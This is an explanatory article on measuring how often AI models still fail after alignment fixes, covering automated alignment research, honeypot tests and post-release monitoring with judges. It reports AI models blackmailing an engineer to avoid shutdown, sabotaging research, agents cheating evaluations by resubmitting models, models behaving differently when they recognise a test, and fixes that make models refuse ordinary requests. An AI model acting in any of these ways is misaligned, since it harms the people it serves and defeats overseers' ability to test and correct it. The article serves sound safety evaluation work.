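In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for fixes to ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and retrained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks.

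The main score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that the fix closes. If a benchmark measures the share of responses that pass, then

remaining failure rate = (1 − share of gap closed) × original failure rate.

These fixes reduced the failures but didn't make them rare. The best method for deception closed 82% of the gap according to the paper's appendix, or 85% according to Anthropic's summary. The best method for sycophancy closed only 26%. Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the original model scored between 5% and 90%, so on a pass-rate benchmark where a fix closed 82% of the gap, the model would still fail on 1.8% to 17% of examples.

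The tests were also too small to establish a very low rate, even if a model had passed every example.

| Test | 95% upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 25 examples, the minimum for a benchmark | 11% |
| 100 audit conversations | 3.0% |
| 200 examples, the average for a benchmark | 1.5% |
| 200 examples, for the best of 150 methods | 4.0% |

The last row applies the correction for repeated repairs, because the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and the study reported the best. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the benchmark scores upwards. In 26 of the 39 attempts that the study classed as cheating, agents exploited this bias by resubmitting the same model in the hope that noise would raise its score.

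#### What the held-out tests add

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method on the visible benchmarks beat the original model on the hidden one for all ten failures. They then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri. In Petri, one model invents scenarios to provoke a failure, and a judge scores the worst behavior in each conversation from 1 to 10. Nobody used the Petri scores to choose these methods, so the scores need no correction for repeated attempts.

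In a closer look at two failures, with 100 conversations per method, the average score fell from 7.5 to 5.65 for deception and from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection. These averages measure severity, not how often the model fails. Suppose scores are whole numbers and 5 or more counts as a failure. An average of 5.65 then means that at least 27.5% of the conversations were failures, because failures score at most 10 and the others at most 4. An average of 2.1 is consistent with any failure rate from zero to 27.5%. To give a residual rate, the study would have to report how many conversations reached the cut-off.

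The agents' fixes transferred much less well when the agents had only one benchmark to improve. One team's fix closed 71% of the gap on its prompt injection benchmark. On two others that the team had not used, the same fix closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other.

A fix can also lower the failure rate by making the model refuse ordinary requests. In a week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, Chen and colleagues rejected 73 of 340 submissions, 69 of them at least partly because the model refused too much. The highest-scoring submission was among those 69, and it scored more than twice as high as the best accepted one. A developer should therefore measure refusals of harmless requests alongside the residual rate.

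Chen and colleagues make no claim about rates in deployment. They describe their evaluations as proxies and did not test whether the fixes survive extensive further training. They first published the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, fits the evidence better. They list rare failures as an open problem because agents can't reduce a failure rate without a way to measure it.

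### A zero rate after retraining

Anthropic has published a result of zero failures, along with the size of the test, for agentic misalignment. This is when a model given a goal and some autonomy does something harmful to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. To train against it, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026, *Teaching Claude Why*) generated tens of thousands of honeypots, which are fictional situations that tempt the model to misbehave. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in these situations lowered the average rate of misaligned behavior on three tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasoning lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%.

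Claude Sonnet 4.5 was one of two released models that Anthropic trained on honeypots like these. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports no misaligned actions on 100 honeypot prompts, compared with a rate of about 11% for Claude Sonnet 4. It also reports none on 50 prompts that tempted the model to sabotage research, compared with over 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.

The rate almost certainly fell. If both models were equally likely to fail on the 100 prompts, all 11 failures would come from the older model only about once in 2,700 tests. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining, because the two models differ in other ways.

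The honeypot and sabotage tests found no failures, but the upper bounds on the failure rates are still 3.0% for the honeypots and 5.8% for sabotage, assuming independent prompts. The honeypot results also come from temperature zero, which can hide failures that would appear at higher temperatures.

Anthropic found that the model's output described the scenario as a test on more than 80% of the honeypot prompts. When researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognizing tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose to as much as 8–9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen signals produced no misaligned actions. The intervention may have changed more than test recognition, but the increase shows that the original zero rate depended partly on conditions that may not hold in deployment. On a separate test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero throughout.

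The training also made the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations very unlike its training honeypots, much more often than the later Opus 4.5 did. They warn that training on scenarios close to the test can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general". Training on conversations in which a user asks for ethical advice matched the best honeypot results with about 1/28 of the data, and did better on a broader audit. Seeing no failures on the test after that kind of training is stronger evidence, because the training data did not resemble the test.

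#### A perfect score without a test size

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the agentic misalignment test, where Opus 4 had blackmailed up to 96% of the time. It doesn't give the number of runs, so a reader can't calculate an upper bound on the remaining failure rate.

Even a large number of runs might not lower the bound much. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the system card for Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic chose not to report full results from an expanded version of the test, partly because the model was aware of being tested. Anthropic described the suite as "many similar variants of three core scenarios". If all variants of a scenario passed or failed together, a perfect score would amount to three passes in three trials, which gives an upper bound of 63%. The true rate is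 probably far lower, but showing that would take evidence other than the number of variants.

Nobody knows how often the failure occurred in deployment before the fix either. The original study, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, reported no evidence of the behavior in real deployments. The fix may have removed a failure that ordinary users would almost never have seen, or one that would have become more common as companies gave models more autonomy.

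### Choosing the next test

A developer who wants better evidence than these reports offer has to choose a method that suits the target rate and the information available.

| Method | Target rate | Access to the model | Knowledge of the prompts | Needs degrees of severity? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sampling | Down to about 3 divided by the number of responses | Responses | Random sample of real requests | No |
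| Sampling guided by a classifier | Same limit for an upper bound; finds rarer failures if they resemble old ones | Responses | Large pool of real requests | No |
| Importance sampling over responses | Low failure probabilities on chosen prompts | Token probabilities, and often weights | The prompts to test | No |
| Cross-entropy search over prompts | About 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 in published tests | Responses | Exact probability of each prompt | No, but needs some early failures |
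| Subset simulation | Below 1 in 1,000, though with few accuracy checks that low | Responses | A distribution the tester can sample and modify | Yes |
| Gumbel-tail forecast | Up to about 1,000 times the scale of the test | Repeated responses or token probabilities | Random sample of real requests | No, but needs each prompt's failure probability |
| Estimates from internals | 1 in a billion, in very small models | Weights | A specified distribution | No, but needs token scores |
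| Red-teaming | Gives no rate | Responses | None | No, though they help the search |

#### Spending 100,000 responses

Suppose the coding assistant's developer wants to show that users see fewer than 100 false claims a day, which is fewer than one in 10,000 requests, and can generate up to 100,000 responses. The developer has the model's weights, a large pool of recent requests and the 150 false claims from before the fix. The true rate, which the developer doesn't know, is one in 100,000.

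Several methods suit this goal poorly. Subset simulation and the cross-entropy search need a prompt distribution that real traffic doesn't provide. Importance sampling or a Gumbel-tail forecast could use 100 responses to each of 1,000 requests, but 1,000 requests can miss a bad group that makes up 0.3% of traffic. If the assistant always failed on that group, it would make 3,000 false claims a day.

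The simplest remaining plan is to sample one response to each of 100,000 random requests. The developer should expect about one failure. The upper bound would be 30 false claims a day with no failures, 47 with one, and 92 with four, which is the most failures the test could find and still meet the goal. But the developer would probably have only one or two failures to study.

The other plan uses a classifier trained on the old false claims. As before, suppose the 1% of requests it marks as risky contain 90% of the remaining failures. The developer tests 20,000 risky requests and 80,000 others, and allows a 2.5% chance of error in each group. The risky requests should produce about 18 failures, and the others will probably produce none. The upper bounds are then

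- 0.01 × 28.4/20,000, or 14 false claims a day from risky requests;
- 0.99 × 3.7/80,000, or 46 a day from all others.

The total is 60 a day. If the judge catches only 80% of false claims, the total rises to 75, which still meets the goal. An even split between the groups would find about 45 failures, but its bound would be about 85 a day, or 106 with the same judge, so it would miss the goal.

The guided plan makes sense if the developer is willing to repair the model again, because 18 failures could reveal a pattern. Simple sampling makes more sense for a final test before release, because it gives a lower bound and is easier to explain. Neither plan could show that the rate is below one in a million.

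### Monitoring after release

Once the product is in use, every request is another trial from the deployment distribution. If a judge monitors the responses, the developer no longer needs the transfer rule to estimate the failure rate on traffic already seen. The coding assistant would reach ten million monitored requests in ten days. If the requests were independent and a perfect judge found no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 in ten million, or 0.3 false claims a day.

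An imperfect judge raises that bound, and some failures may already have reached users without anyone noticing.

| Judge's sensitivity | Upper bound on false claims per million requests | Expected missed false claims in the ten million, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| 40% | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 27 |

*Each row assumes that the judge flagged no failures.*

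The developer can check the judge's sensitivity by regularly mixing known false claims, including vague ones, into the responses it reviews. If the judge wrongly flags one response in 10,000, ten million responses will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and people must read them all before the developer can say that the responses contain no false claims.

Monitoring has to continue because a clean record covers only past requests to that version of the product. Suppose an update raises the rate of false claims to one in 10,000. At 80% sensitivity, the judge would flag the first one after about 12,500 requests on average, or 18 minutes. But if the developer averaged the 100 false claims from the first day after the update over all 11 million requests since release, the rate would look like one in 110,000. The developer should therefore restart the count whenever the model or its tools change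 and also track the rate over a recent period.

This evidence arrives only after users have faced the risk. If the true rate were 60 false claims a day, the highest rate consistent with the guided test, users would receive about 600 during the first ten days. The judge would detect the problem within the first day, but some users would already have been misled. Releasing the assistant to 1% of users first would reduce the daily harm a hundredfold, but collecting ten million requests would then take 1,000 days.

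The developer can avoid part of this exposure by holding each response until the judge has checked it. At a true rate of one in a million, the model would produce about ten false claims in ten million requests. A judge with 80% sensitivity would stop about eight of them, which the developer could study before anyone relied on them. The other two or so would still reach users, every response would take longer, and false alarms would block some good answers. The delay may not be worth it for false claims about running code, but when the failure is giving instructions to make a weapon, it is not enough to count failures after users have seen them.
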